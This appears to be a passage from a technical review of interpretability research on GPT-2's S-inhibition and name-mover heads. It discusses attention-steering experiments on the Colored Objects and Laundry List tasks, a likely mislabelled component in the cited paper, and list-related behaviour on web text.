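The 93.7 percent result shows how strongly the later heads respond to a correct signal. It doesn't measure how well GPT-2 medium could do the task by itself, and it isn't evidence that the model uses the link in this way unaided. The experimenters had to know the right colour to direct the heads to the wrong ones, and because the model always answers with one of the three colours, ruling out two leaves only the right answer. Without this intervention, the same heads make performance slightly worse.

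One control would be to make the inhibition heads attend to the right colour and one wrong colour. If the interpretation is correct, the model should then choose the remaining wrong colour. That would show that the signal can steer the model towards a wrong answer as well as the right one, and doesn't just improve performance in some general way. Repeating the original intervention while holding the movers' queries at their normal values would measure how much of the rise to 81.5 percent depends on the inhibition heads' effect on those queries.

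Even with all four heads set correctly, 63 errors remained. Some of the model's errors on this task have other causes. Head 19.15 attends too strongly to "brown" and copies it, wherever the word occurs, and the model's answers also depend on the order of the colours in the prompt.

### Choosing from a longer list

In *Talking Heads*, Merullo and colleagues devised the Laundry List task, which resembles IOI more closely and allows any number of candidates. Each prompt names several objects to buy, then repeats all but one of them in a different order, and the model has to supply the missing one. A prompt might be "Today, I need to buy a mug, a pear and a pen. First, I will buy the pen, then the mug, and then the", where the answer is "pear". As in IOI, the model has to avoid the repeated words.

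The researchers tested GPT-2 small on 250 prompts for each list length from 3 to 20. The inhibition heads attended strongly to the repeated objects, so they appear to receive the right input in this task without help. But the model got only 64 percent right with three objects and did worse with longer lists. It also strongly tended to choose the last object in the first list, whether or not that object was missing from the second.

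When a prompt had more candidates than the two names in IOI, scaling a single inhibition component could direct head 9.9's attention to the first or last object, but not to each object in between.

The formula for the change in attention scores suggests why. If an experimenter adds a signal of strength α along one direction, the score of object j changes by α · k_j, where k_j depends on the object's key. Suppose three objects have k_j values of −1, 0.2 and 1. The third object has the highest score when α is large and positive, and the first does when α is large and negative. The second can have the highest score only when α is small and the rest of the query favours it.

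Merullo and colleagues therefore varied three components together, one from each of heads 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10. (They left out 7.3 because it had the weakest effect on IOI.) The change in the score of object j then becomes

α₁ · k_j1 + α₂ · k_j2 + α₃ · k_j3

Each object now corresponds to a point in three dimensions. A strong signal can select any object whose point is a corner of the solid that the points enclose. Many more objects can be at corners in three dimensions than on a line, where only the two at the ends can be selected.

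The paper lists the three components as 7.9.6, 8.6.2 and 8.6.10, but the last label is almost certainly a mistake for 8.10.1, which the paper uses in its IOI experiments. Leaving out only head 7.3 makes sense only if each of the other three heads supplies a component, but the list as printed has two from 8.6 and none from 8.10. Anyone repeating the experiment should probably start with 8.10.1 and check it against the code.

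The researchers tried values from −100 to 100 in steps of 10 for each component, which makes 9,261 combinations, and recorded which object got the most attention from head 9.9 on average. The space divided into one region for each object, with large regions for the first and last objects and wedges between them for the others. The wedges shrank as the list grew, and at around nine or ten objects they began to break into pieces.

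The formula explains the wedges and why they shrink, but not the breaks. On a single prompt, it gives each object one connected region with flat boundaries. The breaks may come from averaging over 250 prompts with different objects, or from the layers between the inhibition heads and the mover. The coarse steps could also make narrow regions look broken.

In the final experiment, Merullo and colleagues set the three components to a point in the region for the correct object. Accuracy with three objects rose from 64 to 86 percent. With eight objects it rose to about 51 percent, roughly what the unaltered model achieves with four.

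As with Colored Objects, the experimenters used the known answer to choose the signal, so the improvement shows that the components can control the selection, but not how well the model sets them itself. Even with the right region selected, the model failed on 14 percent of the prompts with three objects and about half of those with eight, so steering through these three components is evidently not enough to determine the answer reliably.

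Merullo and colleagues attribute the model's difficulty with long lists partly to crowding in this small space. The growing number of wedges fits that account, but the experiment leaves out head 7.3 and the other components of the three heads, including any that carry the identity of the repeated objects. If the model can mark "pen" and "mug" as words to avoid, it doesn't have to rely only on their positions. Comparing lists of similar and dissimilar words might show how much the identity signal helps.

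Larger models also did worse on longer lists, but their performance declined more slowly. Pythia-6.9B still performed well with up to about ten objects. The researchers leave open whether these models use the same mechanism with more capacity or a different one.

### Ordinary text

Merullo and colleagues also ran GPT-2 small on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, and looked at passages where the inhibition heads attended strongly to a particular word. Many of these passages were lists. For example, after "serotonin, dopamine, and", the heads attended to the items already listed. In comma-separated lists, they often attended from a comma to earlier items.

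This helps explain the behaviour of head 12.3 on Colored Objects in GPT-2 medium. Avoiding items already mentioned is useful when the next word should continue a list, but unhelpful when the answer has to come from the list, because the right colour is then one of the words the head attends to.

The examples fit the repeated and parallel structures that Franco and colleagues found in the texts that most strongly activated the signal from 8.6 to 9.9. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026), which breaks a model's weights into smaller parts and labels what they do, describes 8.6 more narrowly. It reports that the head suppresses or promotes certain names and pronouns, which affects where name mover 9.6 attends. The two descriptions are compatible, since a writer who has just used a name often continues with a pronoun or a different name.

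Selected examples can't show how often the heads behave this way, or what they do in the rest of the text. The attention patterns also aren't unique to inhibition heads. Merullo and colleagues found broadly similar patterns in heads 6.1, 6.7 and 8.3, although those heads focused less on earlier items in lists.

One could test the proposed function by deleting the S-inhibition heads from GPT-2 small, letting the model continue lists from web pages, and counting how often it repeats an item. If these heads normally prevent repetition by steering the name-mover heads, repeats should become more common, and name-mover head 9.9 should attend more to items already in the list.
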